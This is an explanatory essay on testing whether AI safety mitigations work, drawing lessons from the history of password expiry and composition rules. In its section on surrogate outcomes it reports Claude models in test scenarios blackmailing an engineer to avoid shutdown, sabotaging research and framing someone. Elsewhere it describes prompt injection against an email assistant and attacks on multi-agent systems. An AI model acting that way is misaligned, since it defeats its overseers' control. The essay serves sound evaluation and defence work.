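# How to tell whether an AI safety mitigation works before it becomes standard practice

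## What a placebo mitigation is, and the example of password rules

A mitigation is any measure added to an AI system, or to the way people use it, to reduce a stated harm. Examples include a filter that screens a chatbot's answers for weapon-making instructions, training that teaches a model to refuse requests for them, an on-screen warning, and a rule that a person must approve an AI agent's actions before it takes them. AI companies, their customers and governments rely on such measures, but they usually can't see whether the measures work because the harm may be rare, hidden or yet to happen.

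A placebo mitigation is a measure that people believe reduces a harm but that does not reduce it. Most of the people who designed and spread such measures believed in them, and the term does not imply bad faith. Computer security, medicine and public programmes all have examples that lasted for decades.

Some placebo mitigations do nothing. For example, a guardrail, which is a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it, makes nobody safer if it blocks only requests the model would have refused anyway. Its log will still fill up with blocked attacks. Other placebo mitigations improve only the measurement. If a developer trains a model on the questions of a well-known safety test, the score will rise, but a user who words the same request differently may get the same dangerous answer as before. A useless guardrail mostly wastes money, but training on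 the test also makes it unreliable for checking whether the model is safe. Other placebo mitigations do harm. A filter that ended every conversation that touched on suicide, for instance, might send people in distress to worse sources of advice. A single measure can have more than one of these effects.

The word "placebo" has a different sense in medicine, where it means an inert treatment, such as a sugar pill, that researchers knowingly give so that they can compare a real drug with it. People who rely on a placebo mitigation do not know that it is inert, and they use it as if it were the real drug. A sugar pill can also ease pain because the patient expects relief, but an attacker guesses a weak password just as fast whatever its owner believes about it.

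The nearest existing term is "security theater", which the security writer Bruce Schneier popularised in the early 2000s for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. The two ideas overlap a good deal, but security theater has to be visible to the people it reassures, while the public may never see a placebo mitigation such as a training method. A placebo mitigation often misleads the engineers who built it and have a test score in its favour. Schneier has also accepted that security theater can be worthwhile where people fear a danger more than the facts warrant. That defence mostly doesn't apply to AI mitigations, because a company may rely on them when it decides to release a model, and that decision ought to depend on the real risk.

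### Four terms for judging an effect

Suppose a company with 10,000 computer accounts has ten break-ins in a year. Its base rate, or how often the harm occurs without the mitigation, is one break-in per thousand accounts per year. The company then introduces a new password rule and counts six break-ins the following year. Did the rule prevent four break-ins?

To answer that, the company would need to know what would have happened to the same accounts in the same year without the rule, and nobody can observe that counterfactual. Attackers may have moved on to other targets, or the company may have bought a better email filter. The drop could also be luck. If the true rate had stayed at ten a year, chance would still produce six or fewer in about one year out of eight.

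A control group, the people or sessions that do not get the mitigation, usually stands in for the counterfactual. The company could pick 5,000 accounts at random, leave them under the old rule and compare them with the other half. But with a base rate this low, it might find five break-ins in one half and three in the other, too few to show whether the new rule works. So people use a surrogate outcome, an easily measured substitute for the harm they care about, such as the time a program needs to crack a password or a score on a strength meter. A surrogate is useful only as far as it tracks the harm, and the surrogates used for password rules often did not.

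### Where forced expiry came from

For decades, many employers have had two rules for passwords. A composition rule specified what a password had to contain, typically a capital letter, a digit and a special character. An expiry rule required employees to replace their passwords at fixed intervals, often every 90 days.

Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, traced the habit of changing passwords regularly to military mainframes of the 1970s that weren't networked, as researchers at University College London recounted on their security blog, Bentham's Gaze. The practice became a federal standard in May 1985 with *Password Usage*, from the National Bureau of Standards, which later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standard set a maximum lifetime of one year for passwords in federal agencies. Its examples were one year for systems with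 low protection needs, six months for medium and one month for high.

The main argument was that a thief may have copied a password without anyone noticing, and that the copy becomes worthless if the owner switches to a new password that is "totally independent" of the old one. The argument depends on that independence, which a guideline annexed to the standard would have ensured by having the computer generate every password and display a new one at each change. The standard itself, however, let agencies allow people to choose their own passwords. A person who has to memorise a new password every few months has good reason to pick something close to the last one.

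The annexed guideline also argues that shorter password lifetimes reduce the risk of guessing. An attacker's chance of guessing a random password during its lifetime is roughly the number of guesses the attacker can make in that time divided by the number of possible passwords, so halving the lifetime halves the chance. This argument is correct but limited, and it took thirty years for anyone to publish how much shorter lifetimes help.

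The security officer for each system had to write a compliance document giving a rationale for every setting. If an agency took only the minimum settings, the bureau told the officer to state that an analysis of the system's needs had been done and that the minimum satisfied all of them. An agency could therefore show from the beginning that it complied with the rule without showing that the rule worked.

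### The guidance Bill Burr wrote without data

Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote the text that most people blame for password rules. He drafted it in 2003, and NIST published it in 2004 as Appendix A of Special Publication 800-63, a guideline on proving identity online. Burr wanted to base it on the passwords people really choose, so he asked NIST's network administrators to let him see the passwords on their network. They refused for privacy reasons. "They were appalled I even asked," he told Robert McMillan of the Wall Street Journal in *The Man Who Wrote Those Password Rules Has a New Tip* (2017). Under pressure to publish quickly, he relied heavily on a white paper from the mid-1980s.

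Burr and his co-authors used an estimate instead of data. In the mid-20th century, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had measured how well people could guess the next letter of an English text. They used his figures to score passwords in bits of entropy, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. The first character counted for 4 bits, the next seven for 2 bits each, and later ones for less. A password got a bonus of up to 6 bits if the system checked it against a dictionary of common choices, and another 6 if a rule forced users to include capitals and non-alphabetic characters. An eight-character password scored 18 bits on its own and 30 with both bonuses, which raised the estimated number of guesses from about 260,000 to about a billion.

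The figure of 6 bits for composition was not based on any measurement, and the appendix cautions that the whole scheme is a rough rule of thumb. It also predicts that users would satisfy a composition rule with a capital at the front, punctuation at the end or a dollar sign for an "s", and that rules demanding random-looking passwords would backfire because people would write them down. The appendix does not contain the 90-day rule that reporters later attributed to it. *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) lists that rule among the recommendations, but in the appendix's worked examples users change their passwords every two years in one case and every ten years in another.

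The entropy score was a surrogate outcome. An organisation that used it to check whether a composition rule helped would always find an improvement of exactly 6 bits, because the formula adds 6 bits for having the rule, whether or not the passwords become harder for real attackers to guess. The security firm Sophos explained in Sophos News' *Why NIST’s Bill Burr shouldn’t regret his 2003 password advice* (2017) that a password such as "P@ssW0rd123!" is in theory secure if one person thinks of it, but once a great many people follow the same pattern, attackers know to try it.

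### How the rules reached company policies and audits

Adopters took the rules without the caveats. By August 2005 the trade press was explaining NIST's formulas to government IT staff. Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) also gave the maximum odds allowed of an attacker guessing a password over its lifetime, which were 1 in 1,024 for the lowest level of assurance and 1 in 16,384 for the next. Universities and large companies followed the federal agencies, and many combined Burr's composition rules with expiry periods far shorter than those in his examples.

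Standards and audits then made the practice harder to drop. In 2018, the payment card industry's security standard, which firms handling card payments have to meet, and ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, both still recommended regular password changes (Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*, 2018). An administrator who doubted the rule knew that dropping it would mean an argument with an auditor, while the benefit was uncertain. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research has also argued that organisations add security advice far more readily than they remove it.

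Following the rules took a lot of time. NIST surveyed 4,573 employees of its parent, the Department of Commerce, who had an average of nine work passwords each. According to figures that Habib and colleagues cite, changing these passwords took each person 12.4 hours a year on a 90-day schedule and 18.6 hours on a 60-day one.

In Habib and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents agreed that password expiry made it less likely that an unauthorised person would log in to their account. A company that asked its staff whether expiry worked would therefore have heard that it did. The researchers concluded that people come to believe security advice they hear often enough, even when there is little evidence for it.

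### What the tests found

There were warnings before Burr started writing. In 1999 Anne Adams and Angela Sasse published a study of how people cope with passwords. The telephone company BT had prompted it because its help-desk costs for password problems were tripling every year. Half of the 139 questionnaire respondents said they linked their passwords through a common element, as in "name1", "name2", "name3". The study could not show how easily an attacker could exploit such links.

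Zhang, Monrose and Reiter measured this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), 25 years after the federal standard. Their university, North Carolina at Chapel Hill, made everyone change passwords every three months. Each password needed a letter, a digit and a special character, and nobody could reuse one within a year. The researchers obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 defunct accounts, with at least four consecutive passwords per account, and cracked as many as they could. For 7,752 accounts, they cracked at least one password that the user had later replaced.

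The researchers then simulated the attack that expiry is supposed to prevent, in which a thief has an old password and wants the current one. Starting from an old password, their program tried small alterations in an order it had learned from other accounts: raise a digit by one, swap "!" for "@", move the digits from the end to the front. The most successful search combined up to three alterations from a list of 534. It found a later password in 41% of accounts, taking under three seconds on average when it succeeded. This was an offline attack, in which the attacker can guess without limit, for example against an encrypted file. A live login page locks the account after a few wrong guesses, so for that case the researchers used only the 50 most productive alterations, which broke 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average. Among people who had already altered an old password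 this way once, the offline success rate rose to 63%.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the accounts by NIST's entropy score. The lowest-scoring fifth was the easiest to break, at 54%. But the next fifth was the hardest, at 22%, and the top three fifths were all between 40% and 44%. So above the lowest fifth, a higher score did not go with better protection from expiry. The researchers suspected, but had not tested, that people who invent a complicated password are unwilling to invent another three months later.

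The study could not show whether the three-month expiry rule had pushed people towards weaker passwords or how many break-ins it had prevented. Every account came from a system with the rule, and the researchers wrote that they had no comparable data from a system without one. The 41% also covers only accounts in which they had already cracked a password. If the search would have failed on every excluded account, the share of all accounts falls to about 31%. But their list of alterations was far from complete, and a determined attacker would do better. The search failed in 59% of the accounts they tested, and there the forced change did keep out an attacker using this method.

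Suppose, though, that the condition of 1985 held, and every new password was random and independent of the last. Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot calculated in 2015 how much expiry could then achieve against guessing. Say that in a year an attacker can try a fraction *f* of all possible passwords. If the password never changes, the attacker finds it with probability *f*, or with certainty once *f* reaches 1. If the owner instead uses *n* passwords in the course of the year, the attacker covers only *f*/*n* of the possibilities during the life of each, but gets *n* separate tries. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *f*/*n*)^*n*. As changes become more and more frequent, this approaches 1 − e^(−*f*). Putting in numbers gives the following chances of a break-in within the year:

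| Share of all passwords the attacker can try in a year | No changes | A change every quarter | Ever more frequent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 39% |
| 100% | 100% | 68% | 63% |
| 400% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Expiry helps most when the attacker can only just try every possible password in a year, and even then the attacker succeeds 63% of the time. It makes little difference against a much weaker attacker, who was unlikely to succeed anyway, or a much stronger one, who succeeds regardless. For comparison, adding one random character from the 94 on a keyboard would cut the chance in the 100% row from certainty to about 1%. The old argument about guessing was wrong because it considered the chance of losing one password, when what matters to the owner is the chance of losing the account.

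The best-documented harm of password expiry is the hours people lost to it. Whether it also made passwords worse is less clear than its critics sometimes suggest. Adams and Sasse, and others after them, reported that frequent changes led people to write passwords down or choose very simple ones. But in two online surveys by Habib and colleagues, with 356 and 339 usable responses, people under expiry rules did not report choosing simpler passwords than before or reusing passwords from other accounts more often. They did report coping tricks such as adding a digit to the old password, so the new one was probably no stronger. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the passwords themselves would be.

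Whether password expiry is a placebo depends on the harm. It has some effect against a thief who comes back months later with an old password, though much less than its reputation suggests. It has little effect against guessing, even under ideal conditions. It has none against a thief who uses a stolen password the same afternoon, and phishing (tricking people into handing a password over) often works like that. Composition rules don't help there either, since phishing and keystroke logging work equally well on complex and simple passwords, as NIST now acknowledges. "Placebo" seems a fair description of both rules for most of the benefits organisations credited them with, but it is too strong for the effect of expiry on a returning thief.

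### The reversal

Britain was the first to change its advice. In 2015 GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, told organisations to stop making passwords expire routinely and to ask for a new one only when they suspected that someone had stolen the old one. The guidance drew on work by a research institute that Sasse led. Ciaran Martin, the agency's head of cyber security, compared following the old policies to memorising a new 600-digit number every month, according to Bentham's Gaze.

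NIST took longer. It released a draft *Guide to Enterprise Password Management* (2009) for public comment and retired it in April 2016 without finishing it. Paul Grassi, who led the rewrite of Burr's publication, expected a light edit, but his group started again from nothing and took two years. Burr had lacked data on real passwords. By the time of the rewrite, hackers had stolen and posted hundreds of millions of them from companies such as LinkedIn and MySpace, so researchers could see what people did under the rules. In the new version, published in June 2017, NIST advised federal agencies against requiring periodic password changes and dropped the requirement for special characters. Schneier (2017), in *Changes in Password Best Practices*, welcomed the change and called the old rules "failed attempts to fix the user".

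In a technical standard, "should not" is advice that an agency can depart from. The outright ban came in July 2025, forty years after the first federal standard and fifteen years after Zhang and colleagues' study. The fourth revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) uses "shall not" for both periodic changes and composition rules. An agency must still force a change when there is evidence that a password has been compromised. In place of the old rules, the revision requires at least 15 characters where a password is the only protection, a check against a list of common and stolen passwords, and a limit on failed attempts.

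NIST's ban on expiring passwords applies to federal agencies, but covers national security systems only if the responsible officials agree. It is voluntary for everyone else. Microsoft once followed Burr's rules but had dropped them by 2017. Version 4 of the payment card standard, from 2022, relaxed its rule but still requires a change every 90 days for accounts protected only by a password, unless the firm runs an automated analysis of each account's risk. A shop or bank that handles card data may therefore still have to expire passwords.

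### The case for Burr

"Much of what I did I now regret," Burr told McMillan. Others have judged him more kindly. Grassi pointed out that the document held up for 10 to 15 years and said he would be glad if his own lasted as long. Sophos News argued that NIST was right to publish something, since many users in 2003 were choosing passwords like "password123" and publishing nothing would not have improved them. Burr had also asked for the right data, acknowledged that he didn't have it, and predicted several of the ways users would defeat the rules.

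This is a good defence of publishing the rules in 2004, but a weaker one of leaving them untested for the next decade. Burr's estimate was a reasonable stopgap, but nobody set a date for checking it or named the evidence that would confirm or refute it. Most of the organisations that copied the rules had their own password records and could have checked the estimate against them. A large employer could have exempted a random half of its staff from expiry for two years and counted the compromised accounts in each half. None of the studies described here made that comparison, so the case for withdrawing expiry rests on good reasoning and indirect measurement. It is still stronger than the case for adopting expiry, which had poorer reasoning and almost no measurement behind it.

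Someone judging a new control for an AI system is often closer to Burr's position than to Grassi's. The control is needed soon, and a company may hold the data that would settle the matter but not want to share them. The password case mostly gives that person questions to ask early. Which harm is the control supposed to reduce, and for which kind of attacker? What has to be true of users or attackers for the argument to work, just as new passwords had to be independent of old ones for the 1985 argument to work, and has anyone checked whether it is true? Would the chosen score go up merely because the control is there? Is there a group without the control to compare with? If the control turns out to do nothing, who has the authority to remove it, and what evidence would they need first?

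## Stating the claim so that a test could refute it

Password expiry lasted partly because nobody had said what evidence would count against it. Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that people usually justify security measures with claims that no evidence can contradict, so there is no obvious way to get a useless measure dropped once it has been adopted. Herley wrote about computer security, but people defend AI mitigations with the same kinds of claim.

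### Herley's argument

A password is secure if it will keep thieves out for as long as its owner needs it. A break-in shows that the password was insecure, but no period without one can show that it is secure, because a thief could still guess it later.

The rule "to be secure, a password needs a special character" would be refuted by a secure password without one. Many passwords without special characters have survived so far. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. But a defender of the rule can always reply that the break-in is still to come, and that reply would defend a completely arbitrary password rule equally well.

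The claim that a measure is *enough* for security is easier to refute than the claim that it is necessary, because one successful attack refutes it. Herley concluded that the list of measures therefore keeps growing, since a new attack gives defenders a reason to add a measure but no observation gives them a reason to remove one. For example, using a different random password for every account is enough to stop a thief from using a password stolen from one site to log in to another. If it were also necessary, a person with 100 accounts and 40 random bits per password would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is like learning the first 1,362 digits of pi.

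Rewording the claim doesn't make it much easier to refute. A company can define "secure" as meeting a list of goals and check whether it meets them, but no observation could show that one of the goals was unnecessary. "Without this measure, something bad could happen" is true of any bad outcome that remains possible with the measure. Calling advice "best practice" doesn't make a claim that could be tested. A mathematical proof of security needs assumptions about the attacker. An assumption that attackers can't do something is refuted when one of them does it, but an assumption that they can do something, such as steal the file of scrambled passwords, can't be refuted by any number of years in which nobody does it.

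### Why "improves security" has the same fault

Most engineers would claim only that a filter helps, not that it is necessary. That claim has support if people with the filter come to less harm than people without it. If there is no difference, the claim's defender can still give three replies, each of which Herley accepts as sometimes correct. The first is that the filter may help only in an emergency, as lifeboats help passengers only if the ship sinks. The second is that attackers may have found an easier route this year and could return to the old one. The third is that if an attack hits one user in a million per year, a test of even a good measure would need millions of users and several years to show an effect.

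A safety measure can be worth keeping even if it wasn't needed during the test, like lifeboats on a calm voyage. But if its defenders can choose their explanation after seeing the result, no result counts against them. Herley proposes stating beforehand the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, and accepting that no difference under those conditions refutes the claim. The conditions have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because the defender can always say that the attackers in the test weren't motivated enough. In an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), Herley's question for managers is what evidence would convince them that they're wrong.

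### How far the argument reaches

Much of the problem goes away once a claim names an outcome and a period. A year of observation could refute "Thieves will get into at least 1% of accounts with six-letter passwords within a year," but nothing could refute "Someone will guess a six-letter password," because it has no deadline. Medical researchers can't show that a drug will never hurt anyone, but they still test drugs by measuring rates of illness and death over a fixed period. Herley's argument is about how people word their claims, and he exempts claims about observable outcomes.

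In practice, the one-way ratchet can be reversed. NIST turned against password expiry the year after Herley's article appeared, although nobody had produced a provably secure system without it. But the case for expiry had assumed that each new password was independent of the last, and Zhang and colleagues had shown that often it wasn't. So a measure can lose its justification before anyone has counted the break-ins, provided its supporters said how it was supposed to work. This kind of evidence isn't conclusive, because a measure may work for a reason its designers never thought of.

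Even a well-worded claim can be tested only against the attackers of its time, and attackers change. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) concluded that nobody can call a security mechanism effective in general and for good. One of his examples is seL4, an operating system core that its developers had mathematically proved would keep secrets. About four years later, an attack called Spectre got round the guarantee by exploiting small differences in processor timing, which the proof had not covered. Böhme recommends searching for such counterexamples, patching the system and the method after each one, and repeating the process. This is a good way to find out whether a defence is enough, but because each round ends with a patch, it won't identify a defence that does nothing.

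When a harm is too serious to wait for, a developer has to make a claim about an earlier step leading to it, and then argue separately that this step matters for the harm. For example, since nobody will test a filter on biological questions by counting pandemics with and without it, the claim could be about how long skilled testers need to extract dangerous instructions.

### A form for a claim that can fail

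Suppose a company claims that "our filter makes the assistant safer". The assistant reads employees' email and can send documents on their behalf. An outsider could hide instructions in an email that cause the assistant to forward confidential files, an attack called prompt injection. The filter scans incoming messages for such instructions. To make its claim testable, the company has to answer seven questions.

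| Question | Answer for the email filter |
|---|---|
| Which harm? | Confidential documents leave the company without the user's consent |
| Caused by whom? | Outsiders who can email staff but have no other access |
| Through what mechanism? | The filter removes hidden instructions before the model reads the message |
| Measured how? | Investigators review the documents the assistant sent out, without knowing which accounts had the filter |
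| By how much? | At most half as many cases as without the filter |
| Over what period? | The first six months after launch |
| Compared with what? | Accounts chosen at random, with the same model and other protections but no filter |

People tend to leave out the size of the effect, but a test still can't refute the claim without it. No experiment can rule out that a filter prevents one leak in a thousand. An experiment can only rule out effects above a certain size, so the company has to say how large a benefit it is claiming. If investigators found 40 leaks in the accounts without the filter and 38 in an equally large group with it, they could reject the claim that the filter halves leaks. If they found three leaks without the filter and two with it, the result would be consistent with both a useless filter and one that halves leaks.

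The company should therefore also decide in advance how many leaks it needs to see in the unfiltered group before the test counts. This avoids the lifeboat problem, because if too few attackers turn up, the benefit remains unproven and the company can't count the lack of leaks as a success for the filter. AI researchers often skip this kind of reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

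A precise claim can still be too narrow. The company could count only leaks caused by text in the body of an email, knowing that its filter can't read attachments. The claim would pass the test, but text in attachments would still cause staff's documents to leak. Whoever uses the result should check that the claim covers all the harm they are worried about.

### How a surrogate outcome misleads

A surrogate can predict harm well and still be a poor test of a mitigation. Among existing chatbots, those that refuse more of the harmful requests in a standard test may also help fewer criminals. But once a developer trains a model on that test, its refusal rate may no longer predict how much the model helps criminals.

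A mitigation can also affect the harm in a way that the surrogate doesn't measure. In the heart-drug trial CAST, the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but more of the patients who took them died. The surrogate's scale can mislead as well. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. They point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. On a pass/fail scale, the failures that remain could be the most severe ones.

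Anthropic ran into the training problem when it tried to correct how its Claude models behaved in fictional workplace scenarios. The models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behavior out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Across three scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime, the model misbehaved an average of 22% of the time.

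The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios closely resembling the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when they used transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

Judged by that score alone, the mitigation succeeded. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, which looked for a wider range of bad behaviour. A very different training set, in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, matched the improvement on the test and also improved the audit results, even though it was about one twenty-eighth of the size. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without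 doing much to reduce it.

They saw something similar in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the artificial scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

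The audits are also a surrogate, and the researchers say they can't rule out dangerous situations that their tests miss. The audits were useful because nobody had trained the model on anything resembling them. Anyone judging a mitigation can ask for at least one such measure and for evidence that the developer kept it separate from training. Narrow faults are an exception. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly against a particular jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training), and in that case the claim covers no more than the test does.

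### Safety scores that track general ability

A safety score can also rise when nobody has done any safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked how often this happened. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. On the scale they used, 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

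Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks mostly followed model capability. The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgment, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Both are higher than the average correlation among the capability tests, 0.68. A company could train a larger model, report better scores on these benchmarks and present them as progress on safety, a practice called "safetywashing". Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability, and more capable models were worse at avoiding flattery and at withholding knowledge useful for weapons.

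A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still measure something useful. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, but a particular mitigation shouldn't get credit for that gain. Comparing the same model with and without the mitigation avoids most of this problem, although Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep doing this once a benchmark becomes popular. Their examples include the Brier score, which rates how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It can be useful for comparing techniques on one model, but across different chat models its correlation with plain accuracy was 0.96.

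In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) later ran 53 newer models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more with capability than with scores on other benchmarks of the same kind. For example, one question in BBQ, a widely used bias test, mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

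Disagreement between benchmarks can also mean that a word like "bias" covers several things, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Their results for refusal were more encouraging, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as expected if both kinds of test measure what they are supposed to. A company that reports a higher refusal rate should therefore also report its over-refusal rate.

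Safety benchmarks for AI agents, which act through tools as well as answering questions, have the same problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on several of these benchmarks. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what agents did and label each as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

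Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three of the benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first for not carrying out harmful tasks but second from last for resisting injected instructions, and it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless. A buyer who saw only one of these scores could conclude that it was the safest model or one of the least safe.

### The UK procedure for evaluating safeguards

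Developers don't have to invent a procedure from nothing. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published one in 2025. It covers misuse safeguards, the institute's term for technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally with the attackers considered and the assumptions made.
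2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access at all and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Gather evidence, for example from red-teaming, in which testers attack the system on the developer's behalf. Outsiders should collect some of the evidence or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

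The opening step does much of what Herley asks for because the developer must commit to a harm and an attacker before testing. But the institute's example of a requirement is that safeguards "must prevent" users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. If this is taken literally, one successful attack shows that a safeguard has failed. Few safeguards would meet that standard for long, so a developer needs to know how much resistance is enough.

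The AI Security Institute took up that question in a follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which presents a worked example from *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues. In the example, a hypothetical developer has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer enters that estimate into a model of how far the effort would discourage real attackers, along with estimates of what the AI system could help them do. The model produces a risk estimate, which the developer can compare with a limit set beforehand and update after launch. This is a clear improvement on a test score alone. The weakest part is the step from effort to discouragement, which depends on how criminals respond to obstacles. If a developer guesses at that, the result may look more exact than it is, like NIST's figure of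 6 bits for password composition rules.

The institute said it expected to revise its principles as the field advanced. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* still found no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It recommends shared benchmarks and figures for harmless requests blocked by mistake. It also recommends separate results for each version of a product, because a company may sell the same model with different protections.

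The five steps also don't show whether each safeguard contributes anything. They lead to a decision about whether the safeguards are sufficient, and a developer can conclude that a package of five is sufficient even if two of them do nothing. The institute does allow red teams to attack individual components as well as the whole package, but a component that performs well alone may still block only what another would have caught.

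## Separating the mitigation's effect from everything else that keeps the system safe

Suppose a company puts a guardrail in front of its chatbot, sends it 100 requests for dangerous instructions and counts 90 refusals. The guardrail may have blocked all 90 requests, the model may have refused them because of its own training, or a second filter may have blocked most of them. In live use, a low number of dangerous answers may also mean that almost nobody asked for dangerous instructions.

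To find out what the guardrail contributed, the company can check that it is running, compare the system with and without it, remove the system's protections one at a time, and see whether they overlap.

### Checking that the mitigation is running

In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about the US midterm elections. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) that 14% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that the figure for Anthropic's Claude was one in three. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web interface.

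Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes safeguards meant to prevent political bias, detect misuse and direct people to accurate voting information. If these were on for the website but off for the developer interface, the similar results from the two suggest the safeguards did little to correct answers to the test questions. If they were off in both places, the test didn't measure their effect. Choosing between these explanations requires a record of which safeguards were on for each question.

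Companies had given the same kind of reply before. According to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, Meta and Google responded to an earlier test by saying they expected their consumer chatbots to do better than the developer versions. Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first. This may be a fair objection if the test is meant to assess the chatbots, but voters also use apps built on the developer interface, and they are unprotected if the safeguards are missing there.

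A mitigation can also be off without its owner noticing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. The company uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the contractors' conversations.

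A filter's log is empty both when there is nothing to block and when the filter isn't running. A company can tell the difference by regularly sending a harmless message that the filter is set to block, through every route to the model, and raising an alarm if no block appears. In *JANUS*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar standard to web application defences, counting a correctly loaded rule as working only if they saw it act during a test. Companies can also try to prevent mitigations from being weakened by mistake. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker mitigations than it intended.

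The eleven-month gap also gave Anthropic an unplanned look at what people did without the filters. One of the company's models later searched everything people had typed during the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate red-teaming. Very few contractors seem to have wanted weapons instructions. If the filters had been on throughout, Anthropic might have credited them with a safe year, even though the year would have been mostly safe without them. This doesn't make the filters useless, since a single successful attempt could be catastrophic and the public may include kinds of people who weren't among the contractors.

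### Comparing the system with and without the mitigation

Once the company knows the mitigation is running, it can send the same attacks to the system with and without the mitigation. Everything else has to stay the same. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, did this for a system whose AI agents can run commands on a computer. Each pair of runs used the same attacker abilities, configuration and random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). The defences reduced the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the harmful result, by 10 percentage points.

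The same experiments show why the set-up must not change between runs. Attacks succeeded 24% of the time with one agent, 57% with three agents, any of which could trigger an action, and 86% with seven. These rates are roughly what we would expect if each agent independently had a 24% chance of falling for an attack. The chance that at least one of seven agents does so would then be 1 − (1 − 0.24)^7, or about 85%. So if a company went from three agents to one in the week it installed a filter, the attack success rate could fall from 57% to 24% even if the filter did nothing.

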